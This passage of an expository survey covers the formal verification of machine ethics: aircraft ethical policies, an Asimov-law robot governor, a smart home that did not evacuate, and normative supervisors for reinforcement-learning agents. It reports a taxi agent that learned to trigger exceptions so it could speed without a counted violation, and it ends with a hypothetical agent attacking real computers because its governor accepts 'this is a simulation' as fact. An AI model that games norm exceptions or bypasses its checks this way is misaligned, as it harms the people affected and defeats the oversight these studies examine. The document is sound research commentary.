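*Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) applied this method to ethical decisions. Arkin's governor can veto every attack, but an aircraft in trouble has to do something, even if all its options are bad. The paper's agent may therefore violate an ethical concern when it has no better choice. An ethical policy ranks the concerns by how bad it is to violate each one in a given context, such as a phase of flight, with 1 as the least serious. All the concerns apply at once, unlike contrary-to-duty obligations, which apply only after another violation.

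To compare two plans, the agent first looks at the most serious concern each would violate. The plan whose most serious violation ranks lower is more ethical. If these violations rank equally, the agent counts the concerns each plan violates at that rank, then at each lower rank in turn, until the counts differ, and prefers the plan with fewer violations. Plans that match at every rank are equally ethical.

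In the main example, an unmanned aircraft is lining up for take-off when its brakes fail. A manned aircraft is crossing the runway ahead. There are runway lights on both sides, and a member of the airport staff has strayed onto the ground to the right. A route planner proposes three routes and labels each with the concerns it might violate:

| Route | What the aircraft risks | Ranks |
|---|---|---|
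| Turn left | hitting airport hardware, damaging itself | 2, 1 |
| Turn right | hitting a person, damaging itself | 3, 1 |
| Straight on | hitting a manned aircraft | 4 |

The worst ranks are 2, 3 and 4, so the agent turns left. Going straight would violate only one concern, but the number of violations matters only between plans tied at every higher rank.

In another example, an aircraft is low on fuel and has to land. Landing in a field with people in it carries a risk of rank 5, which rules it out. Landing in a field with power lines or on an empty public road carries a risk to critical infrastructure, which has rank 4. Since these two options tie at rank 4, the choice depends on lower ranks. The aircraft chooses the road because landing in the field with power lines could also hit objects on the ground, a violation of rank 3.

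Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) give a fuller account in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*. In slides that cite that article, Dennis describes the ordering slightly differently. Violations that two plans share are set aside, and the plans are compared by the worst of the rest. If those are equally bad, the plan with fewer violations in total is better. The two versions give the same result on all the aircraft examples and whenever no two concerns have the same rank, but they can conflict when concerns share a rank. Suppose one plan has violations of ranks 3, 1 and 1, and another has different violations of ranks 3 and 2. The first plan is better under the 2013 definition and worse under the slides' definition.

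### Breaking a rule when the lawful plan fails

The agent consults its ethical policy only when it has no ordinary plan left. Dennis and colleagues assume that its ordinary plans are ethical and comply with the Rules of the Air, the regulations that pilots must follow. They point out that people expect a human pilot to disregard those rules if necessary to save a life. An unmanned aircraft that could never disregard them would be less safe than a pilot in some emergencies.

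Their third example involves such a case. Another aircraft approaches head-on, and the rules require a right turn. The agent turns right, but the intruder keeps coming. The agent has used its only lawful plan, so it asks the planner for others. Turning left breaks the turn-right rule (rank 2). Returning to base risks hitting an aircraft (rank 4). An emergency landing carries the same risk, and could also mean hitting objects on the ground (rank 3) and breaking the rule about staying above 500 feet (rank 2). The agent turns left. When the intruder matches that turn as well, the agent returns to base.

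This is a fairly responsible way to break a rule. The agent tries the lawful plan first, and it can justify the violation by showing that every remaining plan is at least as bad. But it may follow the rules for too long. If a lawful plan is achieving its goal while harming somebody, nothing prompts the agent to consult its ethical policy.

The team used a model checker to prove four properties of this example. They let the intruder appear or disappear at any point, so that the checker explored every order in which the agent might try the plans. One of the properties is:

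□(B concern(φ₃) → B others_violate([φ₃, φ₄]))

Here □ means "always" and B means "the agent believes". The concern φ₃ is "do not collide with objects on the ground", and φ₄ is "do not collide with aircraft". The formula means that whenever the agent believes its chosen plan violates φ₃, it also believes that every plan it has not yet tried violates φ₃ or φ₄. All the untried plans are therefore at least as bad in this respect. Each proof took 21 to 25 seconds on a desktop computer and explored 54 states of the model.

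The four properties do not quite prove that the agent always picks the most ethical plan. Suppose that after the left turn failed, the agent chose the emergency landing over the return to base. All four properties would still hold, because both plans risk hitting an aircraft and the properties do not account for the landing's additional violations. Dennis and colleagues say that more properties of this kind can prove the stronger claim.

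They describe the work as preliminary and leave open whether it will scale. To state the properties, they had to add beliefs to the agent's own program, which they consider undesirable because the additions could affect how it runs. They also wrote the routes and their labels by hand for each scenario instead of building a general planner.

### A robot that follows Asimov's laws

A robot experiment shows how quickly the effort of verification can grow. In their 2019 paper *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues built a governor that follows Isaac Asimov's three laws. Under these laws, a robot may not injure a human or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must obey orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect itself unless that conflicts with the first two. The team chose the laws as a familiar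 ethical code for testing and acknowledges that they have shortcomings.

A governor that can only veto actions cannot satisfy the first law, since preventing harm may require an action that nobody has proposed. This governor simulates the outcome of each proposed task. If every outcome would leave a person too close to danger, a planner adds three tasks, each of which sends the robot to a point where it could intercept the person. The governor then compares all the tasks, first by the person's safety, then by obedience and then by the robot's own safety.

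The team tried it on a small humanoid robot, with a second robot playing the human. The first robot obeyed an order to go to a dangerous object. When the second robot was heading for the same object, the first robot intercepted it before obeying the order.

For the proof, the team gave the governor every possible ranking of its tasks. With two tasks, either could be better under each law, or they could be equally good. This model had 1,192 states, and each of three properties, one for each law, took 43 to 52 seconds to verify. With three tasks, the model grew so large that the team stopped the check after a week.

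Many of those rankings were impossible, such as one where task 1 is safer than task 2, task 2 safer than task 3, and task 3 safer than task 1. The governor selects nothing when a ranking is circular, so the team also failed to prove that it always ends up choosing a task. They then assumed that circular rankings never occur and proved all the properties for three tasks. The model still had 1,708,076 states, and the properties for the three laws each took between 64 and 76 hours to prove.

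The model checking by Bremner and colleagues stopped at three tasks, which they consider sufficient because the planner adds three. But in their experiments the robot chose among five: the three interception points and its two original destinations. Since the governor compares tasks in pairs, a proof on paper could probably cover any number of them.

### What the proof leaves out

As Bremner and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can show that an agent in an unpredictable world always does the right thing. They aim to show that it acts for the right reasons, given the information it has. Like Arkin's governor, such an agent can still do harm if that information is wrong. If the sensors in the brake example missed the person on the right, the planner would label the right turn only with damage to the aircraft (rank 1), so the agent would prefer it to the left turn.

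The same thing would happen if the sensors worked but the planner left out the label. The published example contains a smaller omission of this kind. Runway lights are on both sides, but only the left turn is labelled with a risk to airport hardware. This makes no difference while the person is there, but without the person the agent would prefer the right turn for no good reason.

Dennis and colleagues also consider only whether a plan might violate a concern, not how likely or how large the harm would be. Suppose turning right carried a one-in-a-million risk of hitting a person, while turning left was certain to destroy a hangar full of equipment. The agent would turn left, because hitting a person has rank 3 and hitting hardware has rank 2. It would also treat a risk to one person and a risk to fifty as equally serious.

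A designer could add thresholds so that remote risks don't count. Similarly, in most of the experiments with the Asimov robot, two tasks counted as equally safe for the person if both kept the person at least 1.5 meters from danger. But somebody has to choose the thresholds, and the proof does not show whether they chose well.

### The smart home that would not evacuate

Even if the agent has perfect information, the ranking may be wrong. The program printed in the 2013 paper lists the ranks for the brake example in reverse, with 4 for damage to the agent's own aircraft and 1 for hitting a manned aircraft. Under the paper's definition of the ordering, an agent with those ranks would continue straight toward the manned aircraft. A model checker could still prove that the agent always picks the best plan according to its policy.

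Engineers distinguish between verification, which means checking whether a system meets its specification, and validation, which means checking whether the specification is the right one. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, illustrate the difference with a mistake from their own work. They were developing a smart home that followed the principle of double effect, a rule from Catholic theology for actions with both good and bad consequences. They expected the house to turn on the lights and evacuate everyone if there was a fire at night, but it did not evacuate them.

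The model of the house contains a simple causal chain. Turning on the lights lets people see, which lets them leave when the house attempts an evacuation, and leaving makes them safe. Having the lights on has a value of −1, because it uses electricity, and people's safety has a value of 10. The model lists one intended consequence for each action: the lights being on for the light switch, and people leaving the house for the evacuation attempt. If everything without a printed value counts as 0, the five conditions of the rule give these results for doing both:

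| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| 1. The action is not bad in itself | holds: its value is 0 |
| 2. No intended consequence is bad | fails: the lights being on is intended and has value −1 |
| 3. At least one intended consequence is good | fails: the intended consequences have values −1 and 0 |
| 4. No bad consequence is a means to a good one | fails: the lights being on is a means to safety |
| 5. The total value is positive | holds: −1 + 10 = 9 |

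Dennis and Fisher attribute the failure to the fourth condition, which they had overlooked when they built the model. With the printed values, the second and third conditions also fail. They now favor treating the use of electricity as a side effect of the lights being on, so that the lights themselves no longer count as bad. This satisfies the second and fourth conditions but not the third, because the only good consequence, people's safety, is not listed as intended. For the same reason, the house would refuse to evacuate even in daylight. The printed example simplifies the original model, which may have failed for fewer reasons. In Dennis's slides, however, leaving the house has a value of −1, which would make the second and fourth conditions fail again.

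Some researchers hold that a system with explicit values needs no further verification once the people affected have approved those values. Dennis and Fisher offer the smart home as a counterexample, since many people would have approved the model without noticing the problem. They propose checking two kinds of property instead:

- **Correct implementation:** the program follows its ethical theory, which often means that it always chooses the least unethical option. This is verification.
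- **Correct rules:** the program does what people want in particular scenarios. For example, the house always evacuates in a fire, and an aircraft lands on a public road only if no empty field is available. This is closer to validation.

The second kind can reveal mistakes that approval misses. *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* (Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues, 2021) checked the property "if the house believes there is a fire, it eventually tries to evacuate" for two other versions of the smart home. One was utilitarian and chose the action with the highest total value. The other first ruled out actions that broke a Kantian rule against treating people merely as means, then chose among the rest by total value. The property held for both under every possible sequence of changes in context, such as between day and night or fire and no fire. Designers have to think of the property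 themselves, but if it fails, a model checker returns a run that violates it, which shows them where to look.

### Recent work

Ghosh and Smith, in *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions* (2025), achieved much faster checks with a simpler model. They label an aircraft's possible actions before take-off as obligatory, permitted or forbidden. Turning right at 100 feet, for example, is forbidden if there is an obstacle there. An algorithm connects every state of the model to every other, then removes the transitions that involve forbidden actions. They use a model checker to query what remains, for example to find out whether some path leads to take-off. They ran six such queries on models with 3 to 40 obstacles. Each took about 41 to 116 milliseconds, and the times rose only slightly with more obstacles.

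These times are encouraging, but the queries establish less than the earlier proofs. The algorithm removes forbidden transitions before the check, so the checker cannot detect whether the aircraft would take one. Five of the six queries test only whether a suitable path exists. A positive result means the aircraft could take off without breaking a rule, but it doesn't show that the control program would follow that path.

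Other researchers have put verified agents on working robots by giving the agents much simpler rules. In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) used a BDI agent as an independent safety system for a wheeled robot that inspects nuclear sites. Ordinary navigation software drives the robot, and the agent stops it if an obstacle comes within 5 centimeters. The team verified the agent with a model checker and used a second tool to prove that the code connecting it to the robot is correct. They then tested the whole system in simulation and in the laboratory. They did not verify the processing of sensor data or the software that carries messages between the robot's components, so the agent may still fail to stop the robot if either goes wrong.

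This agent's rule is far easier to state and check than an ethical policy because the agent never has to weigh one harm against another. The navigation software, however, remains unverified. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, describe a similar trade-off across the field. Programs that reason with explicit symbols, such as BDI agents, are often more transparent and easier to verify, while machine learning typically scales better. They regard assuring the reliability of autonomous systems as an unresolved problem.

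## Applying norms and proofs to trained systems

The agents that Dennis and Fisher verified store their beliefs and plans as explicit statements, so a model checker can check every combination of them. A neural network stores numerical weights, which training has adjusted until the outputs are useful. Nobody can identify the weight that holds the belief "there is a person ahead" or the rule "do not hit people", so a prover has no premises to start from. Researchers who want such systems to follow norms mostly put the explicit rules outside the network.

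### A supervisor for a game-playing agent

In reinforcement learning (RL), an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. A common method, Q-learning, estimates the total reward each action will bring in the long run, and the trained agent picks the action with the highest estimate.

In 2021, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues kept these estimates and added a reasoner to supervise the agent, in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*. At each step, the supervisor receives the agent's situation and possible actions, removes the actions that break a rule, and lets the agent choose among the rest. It resembles Arkin's governor, but it reasons in a defeasible deontic logic, where a rule yields its conclusion unless an exception or a stronger rule blocks it.

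The team tested the supervisor on a "vegan" version of the arcade game Pac-Man. Pac-Man moves through a maze, eats food pellets and avoids two ghosts. After he eats a special power pellet, the ghosts become "scared" and he can eat them for 200 points each, but the vegan rule forbids this. The rule is about eating, but the agent can only move or stop, so the team added definitions that link the two. Under one definition, moving north counts as eating a ghost if the ghost is scared and no more than one cell from where Pac-Man would land. The prover can then derive a ban on moving north from the ban on eating ghosts.

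A "vegetarian" version forbids eating only the blue ghost. These are the averages over 100 games for an agent that had learned to hunt ghosts:

| Rules | Blue ghosts eaten | Orange ghosts eaten | Games won | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.89 | 0.81 | 87% | 1,504 |
| Vegan | 0.00 | 0.00 | 92% | 1,212 |
| Vegetarian | 0.01 | 0.79 | 94% | 1,414 |
| Vegetarian, avoiding danger spots | 0.00 | 0.88 | 87% | 1,336 |

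The supervisor's log showed how Pac-Man could still break the vegetarian rule. Sometimes the blue ghost trapped him in a corner. In other cases, he reached a power pellet and the ghost at the same moment. The ghost was not yet scared when the supervisor checked the move, so the move did not count as eating it. The team added a rule that kept Pac-Man away from four dangerous spots, which removed the violations without retraining.

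Neufeld and colleagues sketch a proof that whenever the filter leaves any actions, all of them comply with the rules as written. If it leaves none, the supervisor scores each action by the number of rules it complies with minus the number it violates, and allows the best. This score gives every rule equal weight. The proof covers only one step at a time, and a permitted move can lead to a position where every move violates a rule. Even under the vegan rule, two scared ghosts can trap Pac-Man between them, although this apparently caused no violations in those 100 games.

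### Advisers that argue about exceptions

An agent that takes the rules into account while it learns can avoid such traps. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) used the same supervisor during training. In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) replaced the supervisor with a group of advisers who may disagree.

In the main example, the agent is a taxi, and its advisers represent the taxi company and the police. Each adviser is a set of arguments, with a record of which arguments attack which. One norm is that a car must not stop on the road. The company's argument "this is a taxi" attacks the norm, because taxis have to let passengers in. The police's argument "there is a parking spot nearby" attacks the company's argument. The program accepts every argument that nothing attacks, rejects whatever an accepted argument attacks,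 and repeats this until nothing changes. If there is a parking spot nearby, the program accepts the norm, and a taxi that stops on the road violates it.

The taxi learns to estimate the reward and the number of violations for each action. It first keeps the actions with the fewest expected violations, then picks the one with the highest expected reward. Suppose a customer is waiting near a parking spot and the speed limit is 50 km/h. Stopping on the road would earn a reward of 100, and driving to the spot at 70 km/h would earn 80, but each involves a violation. Driving to the spot at 50 km/h would earn 60 and at 30 km/h would earn 40, both without a violation, so the taxi drives at 50. Alcaraz keeps the two estimates separate because, if violations were subtracted from the reward, the taxi would commit any violation whose reward outweighed the penalty.

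Alcaraz tested the design on a grid of 100 squares with three norms, which prohibited driving on the pavement, speeding and stopping on the road. After two million training steps, the taxi earned a reward of 77 without any violations, out of a lawful maximum of 79. In another version, which had no penalty for time spent without a passenger, it earned the maximum of 140.5, again without violations.

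The system needs the advisers only during training. Alcaraz suggests removing them afterward to keep the stakeholders' reasoning private, and reconnecting them to investigate any accident. But then nothing checks the taxi's actions while it is in service, and Alcaraz acknowledges that the system has no formal guarantees.

### Learning to trigger the exceptions

The taxi reached 140.5 partly by exploiting its rules. Driving fast carried a smaller penalty than driving slowly, and the speed limit did not apply when the taxi was running late. Having a passenger in the evening counted as running late, so the taxi learned to wait until evening to pick up its passenger and could then speed without a violation. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance, and counting violations does not detect it.

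The simplest remedy Alcaraz tested adds a step between minimizing violations and maximizing reward, in which the agent minimizes breaches of norms that it has itself switched off. The agent counts as having switched off a norm if it chose an action that made the norm's exception more likely than another available action would have. This remedy produced the right behavior in four of six small test cases, while an agent that only maximized reward behaved correctly in one.

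One failure involved a car that may use the pavement if the road is blocked. The car had not caused the blockage, so it used the pavement even though there was a detour. Another version of the remedy also prefers the most compliant route to a goal. It solved this case, so it got five of the six cases right. In the last case, a smart home takes less than its share of power to leave some for the neighbors, and taking less entitles it to buy extra power. Alcaraz thinks the home should be free to buy it, because it had a good reason to trigger the exception. A version that excuses triggering an exception for a good reason got all six cases right.

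The test cases have only a few states and no randomness, and Alcaraz wrote both the cases and the definition of right behavior. The two better versions also need a designer to mark the goal states. None of the remedies deals with agents that trigger exceptions for one another.

### Penalties for larger networks

Many of these methods store a separate estimate for every action in every state, which becomes impossible in complex environments. In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) trained neural networks to play Pac-Man and enforced the norms with penalties. They described each violation in a temporal logic, for example "at some point, Pac-Man eats a ghost". A small automaton tracks the game and deducts points whenever the description comes true. They penalized violations rather than rewarding compliance because an agent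 that earns points for compliance may prolong the game to collect more points. To find suitable penalties, they tried 100 settings for each set of norms and compared the resulting scores and violations.

Without norms, the agents ate about 3.7 ghosts per game. With penalties for breaking the vegan rule, they ate fewer than 0.01. The team also tried a conflicting norm, which took priority over the vegan rule and required Pac-Man to eat a ghost before his score reached 100. Another norm required him to give up a turn after eating a ghost. This is a contrary-to-duty obligation, the kind that leads to contradictions in standard deontic logic (SDL). The more successful of two training methods broke the duty to eat in about 3% of games and almost never broke the duty to give up a turn. The agent ate 1.1 ghosts per game, although the duty to eat required only one.

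Alcaraz's objection to penalties applies here, since a large enough reward could outweigh them. But giving norms strict priority can also fail. In an example from Neufeld and colleagues, a driverless car that always puts avoiding collisions first never leaves the garage, because every trip carries some risk. In Alcaraz's version, which has a tolerance margin, a taxi allowed one violation took a shortcut across the pavement. Under either approach, someone has to decide how many violations are acceptable, and the evidence of compliance is a measured frequency rather than a proof.

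The experiments also rely on the assumption that events, such as Pac-Man eating the blue ghost, are reliably reported. In a video game, the software already has this information. Neufeld and colleagues concede that the assumption would be strong in many real settings, and suggest that a program that recognizes objects in images could supply the reports.

### Checking a trained system from outside

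Formal guarantees become possible again when the agent has a model of its environment. Alcaraz describes a method by Makarova and Abbas in which an RL agent learns how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. The method uses these probabilities to build a tree of possible futures, then uses a logic of "seeing to it that", like Horty's, to mark the states that break a norm. It then computes a policy that completes the agent's mission without entering those states. The guarantees depend on the learned probabilities being right. Alcaraz adds that real environments often have too many states to store, and that the method does not handle conflicts between norms.

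Priya and Rao (2025), in *Deontic Temporal Logic for Formal Verification of AI Ethics*, checked two systems that sort people into categories: COMPAS, which estimates the risk that an offender will commit another crime, and a system that predicts loan approvals. Their logic adds "always", "eventually" and "until" to SDL, so it can express a duty to remain fair over time. They apply norms to a system as a whole instead of to single decisions. For example, a system with access to people's gender must not explicitly base its decisions on it. They used an automated theorem prover to check such properties against real data and the systems' predictions. Both systems satisfied some properties but failed key ones concerning fairness and non-discrimination.

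This approach does not require understanding how the system works inside, and it can produce counterexamples showing how a property fails. But a property that holds for one set of data may fail for another. The choice of properties also matters, because a lender could ignore gender and still disadvantage women by relying on something closely linked to it, such as part-time work.

The logic also has the same problem as SDL with contrary-to-duty obligations. Norms about what a system should do after it has discriminated can lead to the same contradiction as the norms for the surgeon who skips an operation. Adding the operators "always" and "eventually" does not prevent this, because all the duties can apply at the same moment.

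### Language models as translators and judges

Bringsjord and colleagues needed logicians to turn an English code into formulas, but language models can now work from English directly. In *Formal Raising*, Drechsler and Plump (2026) suggest that a model could draft formal properties from policy documents. Other software would check the drafts for syntax errors, contradictions and redundancy, and human experts would approve the result. A model could also help apply the rules. Alcaraz mentions language models as one way to extract facts from text or images, such as whether a taxi has stopped on the road.

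Misjudging a fact makes a single decision wrong even if the rule is right, but a mistranslated rule is wrong in every case it covers, and a prover will enforce it anyway. Checking for contradictions can catch some mistranslations, but a consistent formula can still differ in meaning from the policy.

There is evidence that language models have misjudged what counts as an obligation. Park, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Deontological Keyword Bias*, took everyday sentences that express no obligation and added phrases such as "must" or "ought to". Each of the six models tested classified at most 4% of the original sentences as deontic. With the added phrases, the rate ranged from 54% for a small Llama model to 98% for GPT-4o. The paper's abstract reports a rate of over 90%, but only the two OpenAI models exceeded that in the detailed results.

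The effect persisted when the question was whether the sentence demands compliance in all cases, which makes it harder to defend the models' answers on the grounds that "you must take an umbrella" has the form of an obligation. The wording also influenced people, though less strongly. On a scale from 0 (no obligation) to 5 (clear obligation), they rated the everyday sentences 1.90 without the added words and 3.33 with them, while GPT-4o's ratings rose from 0.10 to 4.90.

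GPT-4o also made the opposite mistake, recognizing only 6% of a set of sentences that concerned obligations but contained no such word. A translator with both faults would turn friendly advice into binding rules and overlook a duty phrased as "visitors wear badges". Park and colleagues report that worked examples combined with step-by-step reasoning reduce the bias. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested, so the percentages may not hold for current systems.

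### Building norms into training

*Formal Raising* builds on "model raising", a proposal that language models should learn values from the beginning of training instead of having them added at the end. Drechsler and Plump want to guide this process with explicit, checkable properties, using them to generate training examples, shape rewards and identify cases that need a teacher.

Their demonstration is much smaller, a short C program that chooses between actions. Each action is marked yes or no for properties such as "endangers human life" or "deliberate lie", and each property has a priority, such as 100 for protecting life, 50 for truthfulness and 40 for privacy. The program ranks actions by the most serious level at which their violations differ, much as the 2013 aircraft policy of Dennis and colleagues ranks plans. If an attacker asks where somebody is, the truth endangers a life and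 a lie does not, so the program chooses the lie without needing a written exception to the rule against lying. Some properties can also be absolute, and if two actions tie at every level, the program reports that it cannot decide.

Like the aircraft policy, the program does not account for how likely or how large a harm is. Reporting ties is useful because it shows where the rules need more work. But Drechsler and Plump trained no model, so the demonstration gives no evidence that formal properties improve training. They warn against turning the properties into another governor applied after the fact, yet their program only ranks actions that something else has proposed and labeled.

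They acknowledge that the program can reason correctly and still choose an action that manipulates a user if that action is missing the label for manipulation. They also consider it unrealistic to verify the insides of arbitrary language models with current techniques, and recommend proving properties of the parts around them, such as the calls a model makes to other software.

### Where better provers do not help

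Proofs are becoming easier to produce because AI systems now write machine-checked proofs in research mathematics. These systems are unlikely to have difficulty with proofs about the rules of a hospital ward.

A proof still cannot show that a formula matches the intended meaning of a policy, because that meaning is not itself a formula. The smart home that refused to evacuate followed its formal rules correctly. A proof also does not establish that terms such as "scared", "late" or "manipulates" have been applied correctly to real situations.

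Suppose testers tell an AI agent that it is in a simulation but have mistakenly connected it to real computers. A governor with the rule "never break into a real system" would let the agent attack those computers if "this is a simulation" were recorded as a fact in the governor.
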